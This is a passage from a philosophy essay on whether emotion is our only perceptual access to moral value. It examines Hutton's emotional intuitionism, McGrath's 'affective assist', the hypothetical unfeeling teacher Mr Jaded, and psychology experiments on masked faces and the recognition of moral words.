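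A better test would be someone with Fred's upbringing who watches *Roots* after taking a drug that blunts all feeling for the evening. Would he still come to see that slavery is wrong? I can imagine him keeping his theory, but I can also imagine him being struck, without any emotion, by what it permits.

Both seem possible, and which one a reader finds more natural will probably depend on the theory that the reader already holds.

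Benedict also differs from Pius in more than emotion. People who like their neighbours talk to them more, learn more about them and think about them more generously. To isolate the emotion, we would need a Benedict who had read all the couple's letters as attentively as Pius and still felt no warmth towards the couple. He might well keep his old view, but it is less obvious that he would.

### Moral knowledge from fiction

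Wilma's case seems to directly challenge perceptual intuitionism, since she learns that slavery is always wrong without perceiving any slavery. McGrath replies with a parallel case. Betty reads *The Scarlet Letter* and comes to believe that its heroine, Hester, wears a scarlet letter, though Betty hasn't seen the colour. Her case doesn't show that colour experiences are not visual, since a belief about colour doesn't have to rest on a colour experience. Similarly, Wilma's moral belief doesn't have to rest on a moral experience, whatever kind of experience that is.

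This shows that Wilma's case does not refute perceptual intuitionism, but it doesn't explain how she learned anything. Betty learns that the letter is scarlet because the novel states it. Wilma can't have learned that slavery is always wrong in this way, since a convinced utilitarian would hardly believe it just because a novelist said so. She responds to the events the novel describes, much as Fred responds to the events on the screen. A perceptual intuitionist still has to explain what Wilma is relying on.

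The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theory claims only that *some* moral beliefs are justified by perception. Fred's belief could rest on what he sees, and Wilma's on something else. But the article also warns that this something else must not be able to explain Fred's belief too. If horror is enough to justify Wilma's belief, it should be enough to justify Fred's, since he is just as horrified, and we then don't need to suppose that he sees the wrongness of slavery. Restricting the theory to some beliefs therefore makes it consistent with Wilma's case but gives us no reason to accept it.

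Intuition is another candidate for what Fred and Wilma have in common. Wodak (2019), in *Moral perception, inference, and intuition*, uses the same kind of case to argue for it. In an earlier paper, McGrath argued that some everyday moral knowledge must be perceptual because it can't be inferential. Wodak replies that she left out intuition, which he thinks explains what we know about thought experiments much more easily than perception does. Suppose you imagine a runaway trolley and judge that it would be right to divert it. You haven't perceived any trolley, but according to Wodak, intuitions can be about hypothetical cases as well as actual ones.

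So we can't use the reading cases to decide between emotion and intuition, because both work equally well on things we only imagine. Hutton replies to the intuitionist that the abstract principles Fred and Pius found plausible conflict with what they came to believe. This counts against intuitions about principles, but Wodak's intuitions are about particular cases. Hutton also replies that an intuitionist must explain why the moral experience disappears when the emotion does. The obvious explanation is that emotion produces the intuition, which is again more complicated than saying that the emotion is enough. That reply brings us back to Barney's case. Even if intuitionism succeeded, it would not refute the exclusivity claim, which is only about *perceptual* access to value. Emotion could be our only way of perceiving value even if we could also know about value by thinking.

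### Whether imagination can take the place of sight

A perceptual intuitionist might say instead that Wilma sees the wrongness in her mind's eye. Hutton tries to develop this reply on their behalf, using Jennifer Church's theory that moral perception involves imagination. As he presents her view, we perceive that an act is obligatory by imagining the ways we could go on from here. Our moral principles limit which of these ways seem morally possible. If all the possible ones include a certain act, we perceive that act as obligatory. To apply this to Wilma, we only need to suppose that she starts from an imagined situation rather than one she can see.

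Wilma's principles, however, are utilitarian. She can imagine a society that gives enslaved people drugs to remove their physical and emotional pain and uses their labour to do a great deal of good. Her principles allow this, so it should seem permissible to her when she imagines it. A theory on which existing principles limit imagination can't explain how imagination could overturn them. Hutton considers whether past perceptions could supply the moral content, but then *Roots* could change only readers who had already witnessed similar deeds and seen them as wrong. He concludes that the appeal to imagination fails.

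Ratajczyk (2023), in *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension*, thinks he gives up too soon. Principles need not guide the way we imagine possible actions. John Dewey, for example, described deliberation as a "dramatic rehearsal" of what we might do. Imagination can also do more for moral perception than attach properties like wrongness to a scene. Ratajczyk borrows a story from Iris Murdoch about a woman who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law unpolished, undignified and childish, although she always treats her politely. Then she admits to herself that she is snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. She gradually comes to see the younger woman as refreshingly simple, spontaneous and youthful. Murdoch lets us suppose that the daughter-in-law has emigrated or died, so that all of this happens in the older woman's mind.

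This change of moral outlook needs neither new sights nor a deduction from old principles, so it is a third possibility besides the two Hutton considered. It is also much less dramatic than Fred's conversion. But the story doesn't show that imagination can work without emotion. Jealousy distorts the older woman's first view of her daughter-in-law, and she probably grows fonder of her as the view improves. Murdoch calls the attention she pays "just and loving". According to Ratajczyk, Murdoch thought of this love as a selfless kind of knowledge rather than an emotion. That may be right, but few people would expect to have it while feeling nothing. It is also doubtful whether reflecting on someone who has died should count as perceiving them. If it should, Wilma may perceive slavery too, but "perception" then covers much of what most people would call thinking.

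### Emotions that change how things look

In 2022, Hutton thought it speculative and unnecessary to suppose that emotions produce moral perceptions. In a 2024 paper, he takes the idea much more seriously. He explains it with a recording of a spoken sentence that has been turned into a series of whistles. The whistles are meaningless at first, but after you hear the original sentence, you hear words in them. They actually sound different, so you are not just more confident about what they mean. Something in your mind has affected your hearing, and Hutton suggests that emotions might similarly affect what we see.

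His main example is Orwell at the hanging. Orwell wrote that until that moment he had never realized it is wrong to cut a life short. If he had already believed this, and the belief had made the hanging look wrong, he could not have learned anything new from the sight. On the emotional account, he sees that he and his companions are about to end a man's life and feels a stab of guilt, which makes what they are doing look wrong to him, and he forms the belief only after that. People can feel guilty about things that their principles allow, so this account explains how the experience could go against his earlier views.

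Whether Orwell should trust his experience also depends on its source. Hutton imagines Katherine, who has no principle against homosexuality but tends to feel hostile towards gay people. When she sees two men kissing, she feels outraged, and the kiss comes to look wrong to her. Her experience doesn't justify her in believing that it is wrong, because nothing about the kiss makes outrage a fitting response. So a moral perception can justify a belief only if the emotion behind it is justified. But an emotion can be justified without an already justified moral belief, so Hutton concludes that perceptions of this kind can be a starting point for moral knowledge.

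Robert Cowan objected that, in such accounts, the emotion seems to provide all the justification. If Orwell's guilt already justifies his belief, he gains no further justification when the hanging also starts to look wrong. Hutton himself had earlier made a similar complaint about redundancy, but he now answers that an emotion can be justified without being able to justify a belief. Suppose that only a state that represents wrongness can justify a belief about wrongness, and that guilt is a way of being against what you have done without representing it as wrong. Then the perception would give Orwell a justification that his guilt could not.

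This answer is coherent, but it weakens the argument about Fred. If it is correct, Fred's horror might not have been able to justify his new belief on its own, and the perceptual intuitionist's extra step would not be redundant. Hutton still says that his earlier view is simpler, but he now gives simplicity less weight, because emotion and perception interact so much in the brain that the simplest account of a mental process may well be false. He also says that the influence of emotion on perception is only a promising hypothesis, since emotions might just redirect attention.

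The new account doesn't explain Wilma's case. She doesn't see slavery, so her horror can't alter how she sees it, unless it alters what she imagines. So even if the account is right about Orwell, we need something else to explain moral knowledge from fiction, and the emotion itself is an obvious candidate.

If guilt makes the hanging look wrong, then Orwell's visual experience of its wrongness is not itself an emotion, so the constitutive version is false, though the causal version is true of him. But Hutton doesn't claim that every moral perception arises this way, and he describes Preston Werner's account of perceptual learning as complementary to his own. Someone who accepts that vision can represent wrongness still needs a further argument that only emotion can make it do so. The developmental version fits Hutton's account well, since children have to learn to respond with fitting emotions,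 but his account doesn't rule out other kinds of training.

### McGrath's affective assist

McGrath gives feeling a smaller role. She thinks moral experience, if there is such a thing, is ordinary perception with "an affective assist". When her witness in the parking lot watches a parent strike a child, the moral experience is the whole process of seeing the blow and, with the help of affect, judging that it was cruel.

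Affect can help in two ways. It can draw attention to what matters, as when an infant senses that something is off and looks at it for longer. It can also help the witness get from how the blow looks to the judgement that it was cruel. This second kind of help distinguishes McGrath's proposal from the attentional account of Vance and Werner. The proposal also explains what is missing in Maria von Herbert, who understood morality but felt drawn to nothing. On this view, her emptiness makes her worse at *knowing*, because the morally important features of her surroundings don't catch her attention and she has no feelings to help her classify them.

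McGrath can also accept that people sometimes make justified, non-inferential moral judgements while feeling nothing, or even while feeling an emotion that conflicts with the judgement. Hutton has to say that such people are either inferring or having emotions they don't notice. McGrath needs neither claim, because a justified moral judgement need not rest on a moral experience, just as a justified judgement about colour need not rest on a colour experience.

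It is less clear what she thinks a calm witness in the parking lot is missing. She says that affect is not essential to perceptual moral judgement, so the calm witness could apparently know by looking that the blow was cruel. But she also says that the emotional component is what makes an experience a *moral* experience. Together, these remarks imply that the calm witness perceives that the blow was cruel without having a moral experience of it. That sounds odd, but it may be right if the witness sees the cruelty without experiencing it as mattering.

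To support giving affect this special place, McGrath notes that we are surprised when someone calls Julian a fantastic guitarist but has never heard him play, or calls him a fantastic person but has never met him. She thinks we expect such passionate judgements to come from the kind of experience that gives privileged access to their subject. This account works well for enthusiastic praise but less well for judgements of injustice, because nobody is surprised when someone condemns an unfair law after only reading about it.

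How much of the exclusivity claim is true on McGrath's view depends on what we count as perceptual access. If the calm witness's judgement counts, the constitutive and causal versions are both false. If only the kind of access McGrath treats as privileged counts, affect is always part of it and helps to produce the judgement. That is close to the causal version, but it concerns affect in general and not emotion, since an infant's sense that something is off need not be anger, horror or guilt. The developmental version could be true on either reading, because McGrath suggests that moral education builds on this early reaction, though she doesn't argue that it has to.

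## The experienced judge who feels nothing

Emotional intuitionists have to explain away anyone who perceives a wrong while feeling nothing. Hutton says he has found no compelling case of this in the literature, where most authors discuss examples like the burning cat, so he invents one on his critics' behalf.

Mr Jaded is a teacher who often meets rudeness in the classroom, and he can always tell when a pupil is being rude. He can't give principles that cover all the kinds of rudeness he recognizes, and says only that he "knows rudeness when he sees it". In the past he may have disliked insolent pupils and sometimes got angry with them, but he no longer reports feeling anything and just sends them to the headteacher.

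### Why he is hard to explain away

Barney may have failed because he lacked years of experience with pity and guilt, rather than because he felt nothing while watching *Roots*. Mr Jaded has that experience and lacks only the emotion of the moment, yet he still judges correctly.

He is also harder to explain than Audi's onlooker at the food line, who could have inferred the injustice from the principle that equal need calls for equal shares. Mr Jaded doesn't seem to have any principle from which to infer that Sam and Jonny are being rude, and he isn't discovering a new abstract truth about rudeness. He seems to find out that they are being rude simply by watching and listening to them. If so, the constitutive and causal versions of the exclusivity claim are both false, though this case doesn't refute the developmental version.

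Hutton assumes that rudeness is a moral property and invites readers who disagree to substitute another. But "rude" is a thick term, like "bullying", and a boy in the back row may recognize a rude answer as quickly as Mr Jaded does and think it is wonderful. So we should suppose that rude answers also strike Mr Jaded as *bad*. Otherwise, his case shows only that someone can calmly recognize a kind of behaviour.

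### Emotions he doesn't notice

We know about Mr Jaded's emotions only from his own reports, and Hutton first replies that Mr Jaded has emotions he can't detect by introspection. David Hume said something similar about people who act with determination but deny that any emotion is moving them. He thought they have calm passions, which are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation". Mr Jaded still punishes rudeness, so perhaps a calm dislike of it moves him.

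Hume had a special reason to believe in calm passions, because he thought all motivation comes from passions. Someone who doesn't share that theory can say Mr Jaded follows school policy or acts out of habit. But Hutton also mentions two recent philosophers with views similar to Hume's. Patricia Greenspan describes "tamped-down" feelings that people don't ascribe to themselves, and Peter Goldie argues that someone can have an emotion without being reflectively conscious of it.

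An emotion could escape Mr Jaded's notice in two ways. It might be a faint feeling he pays no attention to, like the hum of a refrigerator that you notice only when it stops, or it might be a reaction he doesn't feel at all. A faint feeling would fit the constitutive version well, since it could be his experience of the rudeness. An unfelt reaction fits less well, because it is odd to call something an experience if there is nothing it is like to have it. Hutton can answer that his definition of moral experience doesn't require it to be felt. But then an unconscious *non-emotional* state could also qualify, and he would need some other reason to call Mr Jaded's state an emotion.

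### The masked-face experiments

Hutton draws that reason from laboratory work. When experimenters flash a picture of a spider for about 25 milliseconds and then cover it with a neutral picture, people may frown, sweat and have a faster heartbeat, yet they often report no emotional feeling. He also cites evidence that such reactions can influence how much people think a drink is worth.

That evidence comes from *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, 2005). In the first study, 39 undergraduates rated their thirst and then classified faces as male or female. Before each of these faces, a cross appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a different face for 16 milliseconds. The face to be classified then appeared for 400 milliseconds, masking the earlier one. The hidden faces were neutral in the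 first eight trials. In the next eight, they were all happy, all neutral or all angry for each student.

The students then poured themselves a lemon-lime drink and drank as much as they liked. They also rated their mood and arousal, some before the drink and some after it. Winkielman and colleagues estimated that students whose thirst was one standard deviation above the average poured 79 millilitres and drank 46 after happy faces, but poured 37 and drank 12 after angry ones. The faces had no reliable effect on students who weren't thirsty. They also didn't change anyone's reported mood, even among students who rated it straight after the faces were shown. When the students later had to choose which of two faces had just flashed up, they were right 51.6% of the time, no better than chance.

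The second study gave 29 students a single sip and asked how much they would pay for a can. Those who answered at once offered 37 cents after happy faces and 19 cents after angry ones. The thirstier students among them offered 38 and 10 cents. The difference disappeared among students who filled in a mood questionnaire first. The questionnaire covered twenty feelings, including hostility, irritability and fear, and the thirsty students showed no effect of the faces on any of them.

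Winkielman and colleagues conclude that a reaction can change what people do and still be inaccessible to introspection. They admit that they may have missed a change in mood. They also consider whether the faces merely prompted unconscious thoughts about the drink. Against this, they point out that thirst made a difference but hunger didn't, and that the faces affected how much the students wanted the drink but not how sweet or delicious they found it. This is a good reply, although the samples were small, and the price estimates came from only about half of the 29 students.

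### Whether Mr Jaded reacts in the same way

These experiments make it reasonable to look for an unfelt reaction in Mr Jaded, but his situation is very different because he is looking straight at the pupil, while the students couldn't see the expressions that affected them. Winkielman and colleagues also note that other hidden stimuli, such as pictures of snakes flashed to people with phobias, have produced conscious feelings, so people can feel a reaction even when they don't see its cause.

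Hidden reactions may also wear off. In both studies, the students later saw a second set of faces with the opposite expression, happy or angry, and these had no significant effect. Winkielman and colleagues suggest that the students may have become used to such faces, or that one kind of reaction may be hard to replace with its opposite. If the first explanation is right, a hidden reaction can fade within a single session. Years of insolence might then have worn out Mr Jaded's hidden reactions along with the ones he used to feel.

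The reactions in the laboratory were also crude. According to Winkielman and colleagues, reactions to hidden expressions seem to be mainly positive or negative, and people who see an expression very briefly have trouble telling anger from fear, disgust or sadness. A vague negative reaction wouldn't let Mr Jaded tell rudeness from shyness, boredom or clumsiness, so he must rely on something else, such as a trained ear for tones of voice. At most, the reaction could mark what he has noticed as bad. His judgement would then involve something like McGrath's affective assist, except that he wouldn't feel the affect.

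Finally, the students' reactions seem to have been directed at a drink that had nothing to do with the faces. If Mr Jaded's emotion is to be his experience of Sam's rudeness, it has to be about what Sam said. A hidden bad mood that lowered his opinion of everything in the room wouldn't be enough. Winkielman and colleagues claim only to have found unconscious affect, and leave it to future research to find reactions specific enough to be called "unconscious emotion". Winkielman, Berridge and Sher (2011), in *Emotion, consciousness, and social behavior*, go further and present evidence for emotions that are truly "unfelt".

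So Mr Jaded could have an emotion he doesn't feel, but we would need evidence about *him* to believe it. Hutton partly accepts this. He says that if we had a real Mr Jaded, we could measure whether his body and brain react in ways that match anger and dislike.

### Inferences he can't put into words

Hutton's other reply is that Mr Jaded infers that his pupils are being rude, in which case he isn't having a moral experience. He may be applying principles that he can't state. People learn to put general principles into words by studying subjects like philosophy, and someone who hasn't learned to do this may still have general views about what is rude. Mr Jaded could have formed such views years ago, when pupils still made him angry.

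Or he may reason by analogy, which has the following form:

1. An earlier act was rude.
2. This act is similar to it in the respects that are relevant to rudeness.
3. So this act is rude.

On this account, for every new instance of rudeness, Mr Jaded could point to an old one that he thinks resembles it in the right way. Hutton finds this plausible because the teacher has seen so much.

People often know more than they can say, but this unspoken knowledge need not consist of beliefs. Native English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", though most couldn't explain why. It would be strange to say that they infer the order from a belief about adjectives. If Mr Jaded believes a principle about rudeness, it should also help him to do other things, such as warn a new teacher about what to expect or realize that he was rude to his own sister. If he can use the information only when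 a pupil is misbehaving in front of him, he is more like someone who recognizes the sound of a piano without any beliefs about its timbre.

The reply is also in some tension with Hutton's refusal to credit Fred with unconscious anti-utilitarian principles. Hutton defends this refusal by saying that Fred can state his principles and that they don't support his new belief. But if a teacher's real principles go beyond what he can state, it is harder to be sure that Fred has stated all of his.

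Analogy leaves Mr Jaded's skill at recognizing rudeness largely unexplained. Suppose Sam answers "Yes, sir" with a slight bow. His words match those of a polite boy in the previous lesson, but his bow resembles the gesture of a girl who used to salute. To draw the right comparison, Mr Jaded must already know which resemblance matters, and knowing that is most of what it takes to recognize rudeness.

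### Whether all experts would be inferring

A birdwatcher may recognize a distant hawk by the way it flies without being able to say what about its flight she recognizes. She has also seen many other hawks she could compare it to. If these facts are enough to make Mr Jaded's judgement an inference, then the birdwatcher is also making an inference, and so are most of us when we recognize our friends by their faces.

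Some philosophers would accept this, and would say the same about Audi's shouting, red-faced man. But if they are right, perceptual intuitionism is false whatever we say about emotion, and Mr Jaded is only one of many examples. An emotional intuitionist who thinks the birdwatcher *sees* that the bird is a hawk needs to explain how Mr Jaded differs from the birdwatcher.

Reiland's point about pines applies to hawks too. They look fairly alike in flight, whereas a shrug, a silence and a "Yes, sir" can all be rude, which makes it harder to see how practice alone could train someone to perceive rudeness. But this variety doesn't clearly favour inference, because it also makes it harder to find one principle that covers every case, or an earlier case that is similar enough.

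### Whether anyone could count as a counterexample

An emotional intuitionist who can use both replies seems to have an answer to every calm judge. If the judge reports no feeling, the intuitionist can say the emotion is hidden. If instruments find no hidden emotion, the intuitionist can say the judge is inferring, from tacit premises if the judge can't state any. Hutton presents the replies as alternatives and claims only that each is a viable way to defend his view. People do have reactions they don't notice, and they do reason from assumptions they can't state. But if we may use either reply without separate evidence for it, no calm judge could count against emotional intuitionism.

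Hutton's opponents could defend themselves in the same way. A perceptual intuitionist could say that Barney did see slavery as wrong but didn't notice that he had. Hutton could fairly ask how anyone knows this, and we can ask him the same about Mr Jaded's emotions.

The possibility of hidden emotions also raises a problem for Hutton's other examples. He expects Benedict, who never warmed to his unmarried neighbours, to go on condemning couples like them. We can stipulate that Benedict has no fondness for them, but we base our prediction about him on what we know of real people who seem cool towards their neighbours. If emotions can be hidden, some of those people may be fond of their neighbours without knowing it. We would then know less than we thought about how people judge when emotion is absent.

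The view is, however, testable in principle. A judge who showed no bodily sign of emotion, and whose judgements didn't depend on any beliefs that could serve as premises, would be a counterexample. Hutton suggests how to look for the emotion but doesn't explain how to tell whether the judge is making an inference.

### Concepts learned through emotion

In a note, Hutton mentions the suggestion that rudeness is a "historically affective concept", one that people can acquire only on the basis of emotion. He cites Linda Zagzebski's *Emotion and Moral Judgment* (2003) and Glen Pettigrove and Koji Tanaka's *Anger and Moral Judgment* (2014). If this is right, Mr Jaded must once have been offended or angry, or he wouldn't know what rudeness is. Hutton uses the point to support his claim that Mr Jaded has a stock of old emotional judgements to reason from.

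It is hard to imagine teaching someone what rudeness is if they have never taken offence at anything. You could list things not to do, but they might not see what the items had in common. People can learn new forms of rudeness without emotion. A visitor to a country where it is rude to point the soles of your feet at people may soon notice when others do it, though it never offends her. But she knew what rudeness was before she arrived, so a real test would require someone who had never taken offence. Studies of people with reduced emotion come closest to this.

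Even if people need emotion to learn what rudeness is, they may not need it to perceive that someone is being rude. Perceptual learning could let Mr Jaded recognize rudeness without anger, just as someone who was once stung can recognize a wasp without pain. But sometimes we still need the capacity through which we learned a concept to perceive that it applies. A man who goes blind still has the concept of red, which he acquired through sight, but he can no longer see that a tomato is red.

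Mr Jaded seems more like the person who was stung, because he picks out new rude remarks all day, whereas the blind man can't pick out red things by looking. An emotional intuitionist might reply that Mr Jaded is like a blind man who has learned to tell ripe tomatoes by squeezing them, and so knows which are red without perceiving their redness. That may be so, but the claim that he first learned about rudeness through anger doesn't support it.

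The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* draws a related distinction. Explanatory sentimentalists think that sentiments fundamentally explain why people have moral thoughts, while judgement sentimentalists think that moral judgements consist of emotions or other non-cognitive states. An explanatory sentimentalist could accept Mr Jaded as he is, because his old anger could explain his present verdicts. A judgement sentimentalist might accept him too, since he presumably wants to stop the rudeness and the article counts desires and plans as sentiments. However, wanting to stop the rudeness is not the same as experiencing it emotionally.

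Hutton doesn't want to rely heavily on the idea of historically affective concepts, because there might be similar cases that don't involve them. For example, an experienced football referee might tell at once that a tackle was unfair and feel nothing about it. He may have learned what counts as unfair from a rulebook and training videos. But because he has a rulebook, it is more natural to say that he infers his verdicts from rules. Perhaps when we can teach a moral concept without emotion, it is often because we have principles that the learner can apply. The best counterexample would be someone who learned a moral concept without emotion from examples and corrections, with no principles to apply.

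### Detecting rudeness without appreciating it

A defender of emotion could also accept that Mr Jaded feels nothing and infers nothing, but say that he only *detects* rudeness. An airport dog can find heroin without any idea what is bad about it. In the same way, Mr Jaded may detect every rude remark without the awareness of its badness that an angry teacher would have.

McGrath connects her idea of privileged access with Mark Johnston's *The Authority of Affect* (2001). She says Johnston would describe the pull and repulsion of things that matter as evaluative experience, and would say that someone who isn't affectively engaged could be "blind" to it. Mr Jaded would then resemble Maria von Herbert, since he recognizes every rude remark but none of them repels him.

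The comparison with the dog is unfair to Mr Jaded, since he can explain why rudeness matters and the dog can't explain anything about heroin. McGrath's example of a pretzel is a better comparison. You can see that a pretzel is salty without inferring it, but you haven't tasted the salt, and tasting is the experience that gives privileged access to saltiness. Perhaps Mr Jaded still sees rudeness in this way but no longer feels it.

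This description of Mr Jaded is attractive, but it doesn't save the exclusivity claim. If you can see that a pretzel is salty, taste isn't your only perceptual access to saltiness. Likewise, if Mr Jaded can see or hear that a remark is rude and bad, emotion isn't our only perceptual access to value, though it may be the best. A defender of the claim would have to say that only appreciation counts as access. But if appreciating something's value just means feeling it, the claim is trivially true.

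Some philosophers explain value itself through emotion. On their view, a remark is offensive if it merits offence, just as something is admirable if it merits admiration. Even on this view, someone who takes no offence can perceive that a remark is offensive, because we can often tell that something merits a response we don't have. A comedian on the day of her mother's funeral may still know which of her jokes deserve a laugh. Similarly, Mr Jaded may recognize that Sam's remark merits an anger he is too tired to feel.

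This view of value makes the developmental version more plausible, because it is hard to see how someone who had never taken offence could understand what it is to merit offence. It also suggests that an angry teacher responds to the remark more fully than Mr Jaded does. That may be true, although a teacher who took offence whenever a pupil deserved it would probably find it hard to keep teaching.

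### Tests for a real Mr Jaded

To look for hidden emotion, we could show a real Mr Jaded short films of pupils, some rude and others just as loud but harmless. Electrodes would record his frown muscles and sweating, and he would press a button as soon as he decided whether the pupil was rude. If he has a hidden emotion that reveals the rudeness to him, his body should react more strongly to the rude pupils, and the reaction should begin before he decides. A reaction that began afterwards might only result from his decision.

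We could also use the drink measure from Winkielman and colleagues. He would arrive thirsty, watch several rude pupils or several harmless ones, and pour himself a drink before anyone asked about his mood. If rudeness still affects him without his feeling it, he should pour less after watching the rude pupils than after watching the harmless ones. If he poured the same amount, that would be evidence only against a general negative reaction, because an emotion directed at the pupils might not affect his thirst.

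Even an early reaction might contribute nothing to his judgement. To find out, we could give him a drug that dampens such reactions and see whether he still recognizes rudeness. He would also have to do an equally difficult non-moral task, such as telling which pupils are short of sleep, in case the drug made him slower in general. If he got worse only at recognizing rudeness, this would support the view that he depends on emotion. If he did as well as ever without the reaction, emotional intuitionists would have to explain his judgement as an inference.

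We can test for inference by taking away a premise. Suppose Mr Jaded's model of insolence has always been a boy who stared at the ceiling whenever a teacher spoke to him, and we convince him that the boy was trying not to cry. If he judges other pupils who stare at the ceiling by analogy with that boy, he should become less sure that they are rude. If practice has changed how such behaviour looks to him, the next pupil who does it may still look rude at first, even though he now doubts it. To test for tacit principles, we could give him written accounts that include every relevant detail, such as pauses and tones of voice. A principle should work about as well on paper as in the classroom, so if he did well only in the classroom, he would probably be relying on trained perception.

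Even if the judge passed all these tests with no sign of emotion or inference, we would still need experiments on perception itself to learn whether rudeness was part of what he saw and heard or only part of his verdict. An emotional intuitionist could also suggest that his emotion was too faint for the instruments to detect, so we should agree beforehand on how strong a reaction has to be to count.

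Appreciation needs a different test, because asking whether he feels anything would make the answer trivial. We could ask him to rank incidents by how bad they are, and compare his ranking with those of good teachers who still get angry. We could also see whether he steps in when someone is rude to a stranger at a bus stop, where it isn't his job. If he ranked the incidents as well as those teachers and stepped in as readily, it would be hard to say what he had failed to appreciate. But if he treated a muttered joke and a taunt about a dead parent as equally bad, he would be missing something about their value, even if he reliably recognized both as rude.

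## Experiments on vision and moral content

If years of teaching have changed how rude pupils look and sound to Mr Jaded, experiments on perception should be able to detect it. Psychologists can flash a scene so briefly that nobody has time to think about it, or change how an event looks without changing what people know about it. The experiments so far have mostly tested students, not experienced teachers, but some psychologists take them to show that morality affects what people see.

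Someone who sees at a glance who hit whom has seen a base property, but may not have seen anything *as wrong*. Moral concerns could also affect what people attend to, remember or conclude without affecting how anything looks. An experiment can help decide between calm and emotional perception only if we know what the participants felt, and few experimenters have measured this.

### Moral words near the threshold of awareness

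Gantman and Van Bavel (2014), in *The moral pop-out effect*, flashed strings of letters on a screen and asked people whether each string was a word. Some of the words were related to morality, such as "kill", "just" and "should". The others, such as "die", "even" and "could", were about as long and as common in English. A mask followed each string to stop people from processing it further. People recognized more of the moral words than of the others, but only when the strings appeared for roughly 40 to 60 milliseconds. With shorter exposures they could hardly see any words, and with longer ones they saw nearly all of them.

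The effect is small but fairly dependable. *Exposure to Justice Diminishes Moral Perception*, by Gantman and Van Bavel, reports two later experiments with students at New York University. In the first, 79 participants saw each string for 40 milliseconds and recognized 63% of the moral words and 58% of the others.

Even if this is an effect on vision, the students didn't perceive any wrongdoing. Someone who quickly spots the word "evil" has only seen some letters and grasped what they mean. Vance and Werner more reasonably cite the 2014 experiments as evidence about attention.

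The experiments are also weak evidence about the role of emotion. A separate group of students had rated the moral words as more arousing and more extreme than the non-moral words. When Gantman and Van Bavel controlled for these ratings, the moral words still had an advantage. But one group's average ratings are a poor guide to what another student feels when he or she sees the word briefly.

### Fashion words

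In *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas?*, Firestone and Scholl (2015) offered a simpler explanation. People recognize "doctor" more easily if they have just read "nurse", an effect called semantic priming. The moral words were related to one another, unlike words such as "even" and "could", so reading "crime" could have made "justice" easier to recognize, and "justice" could have done the same for "law".

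To test this, Firestone and Scholl first repeated the experiment with a longer list of moral words and found the same advantage. They then replaced the moral words with words about fashion, such as "pajamas" and "stiletto", and in another experiment with words about transport. These words also had an advantage over unrelated ones. Since vision is unlikely to be specially tuned to fashion or transport, Firestone and Scholl concluded that the effect comes from memory. To recognize a word, you have to see the letters and retrieve the word from memory, and priming helps with the retrieval.

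Firestone and Scholl's broader critique, *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), argues that studies claiming to show effects of beliefs, desires or emotions on what we see have mostly found effects on something else, such as judgement, attention or memory. One example is the claim that a room looks darker to people who have just recalled doing something unethical. In an earlier paper, *"Top-Down" Effects Where None Should Be Found*, Firestone and Scholl asked such people to match the room's brightness to one of several grey patches. If guilt darkened everything they saw, it would also darken the patches, and the two distortions would cancel out. But people who had recalled a bad deed still picked darker patches, so the memory must have affected their answers and not how bright the room looked. Firestone and Scholl also point out that people almost never notice these supposed changes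 in their own experience.

This critique is a problem for Hutton's suggestion that Orwell's guilt changed how the hanging looked to him, but less so for perceptual learning, which needn't depend on what an observer believes or feels at the time.

### Justice and the moral-word effect

Gantman and Van Bavel accept that memory for meanings plays some part, since people need it to tell "kill" from a nonsense word. They object that Firestone and Scholl didn't randomly assign people to the moral and fashion versions, and that similar results can have different causes. They also doubt that "kill" primes "just" the way "pilot" primes "airport". These are fair objections to the claim that priming explains everything. But the fashion words show that a list of related words can have this advantage even when its topic doesn't matter much to people.

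Gantman and Van Bavel then tried to show that the effect depends on a desire for justice. Before the word task, their 79 students studied a poster of eleven wanted murderers. The police had arrested eight of them in one version and two in the other. The moral words had an advantage of eight percentage points among students who saw that most of the killers were free, and three points among the rest. In the second experiment, 85 students read a newspaper story about a homeless man stabbed to death while helping a woman. The last line said either that the police had caught the killer or that they had not. For words shown for 40 to 60 milliseconds, the advantage was ten points when the killer was free and five when the police had caught him. Gantman and Van Bavel argue that priming can't explain these differences, because the two groups in each experiment had read almost the same words.

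The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. In both experiments, the key result was at the edge of statistical significance. In the first, Gantman and Van Bavel added 40 students after analysing the results of 39, which makes a chance finding more likely. The two experiments also show different patterns. In the newspaper experiment, students recognized more moral words when the killer was free (79% against 71%). In the poster experiment, they recognized slightly fewer (61% against 65%), and the advantage of moral words over other words grew only because recognition of the other words fell further.

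Gantman and Van Bavel also report that when justice was lacking, the moral words had an advantage on the very first trial, before any of them could have primed another. But they seem to have estimated this advantage from the trend over the whole experiment, and the estimate could be wrong if priming builds up quickly at the start.

Even if the effect of justice is real, an unsolved murder might keep thoughts of crime and punishment active in memory, which would help people recognize moral words without changing how the letters look. Gantman and Van Bavel say that an active goal makes related ideas more accessible, and they admit that their method can't fully separate this from perception. They argue against fear as an explanation because the students who thought a killer was free didn't recognize more words overall. But they didn't measure what the students felt, and a student who reads that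 a murderer has escaped may well be angry.

### Faces and payoffs

Vance and Werner also describe an experiment in which Anderson and colleagues showed participants faces with neutral expressions beside captions such as "threw a chair at his classmate" or "passed a man on the street". The experimenters later showed a different picture to each eye. This produces binocular rivalry, in which people usually see one picture for a few seconds and then the other. Faces that had appeared with descriptions of bad behaviour stayed visible for longer.

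This would be an effect on what people consciously see, but it falls well short of showing that they see wrongness. A face can hold your attention because you associate it with something unpleasant, and the man in the picture was doing nothing wrong. The result is also in doubt, because Stein and colleagues (2017) looked for the same effect in *No Impact of Affective Person Knowledge on Visual Awareness* and didn't find it.

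Another experiment that Vance and Werner discuss gives better evidence that attention affects moral decisions. Teoh and colleagues asked people to accept or reject ways of dividing money between themselves and a stranger. On some trials, the experimenters randomly chose whether participants saw their own payoff or the stranger's first. When participants had only a second and a half to decide, the order affected how generous they were, so attention was a cause of their generosity and not just a sign of it. But the participants were looking at sums of money, and someone can take account of a stranger's payoff without the division looking fair or unfair.

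### Seeing who did what to whom

Experiments on causation come closer to the perception of an act. If one disc slides up to another and stops, and the second immediately moves off, it looks as if the first *pushed* the second. If the second disc moves off half a second later, it seems to move by itself. You don't have to work this out, and it looks this way even though you know the discs are only coloured shapes on a screen.

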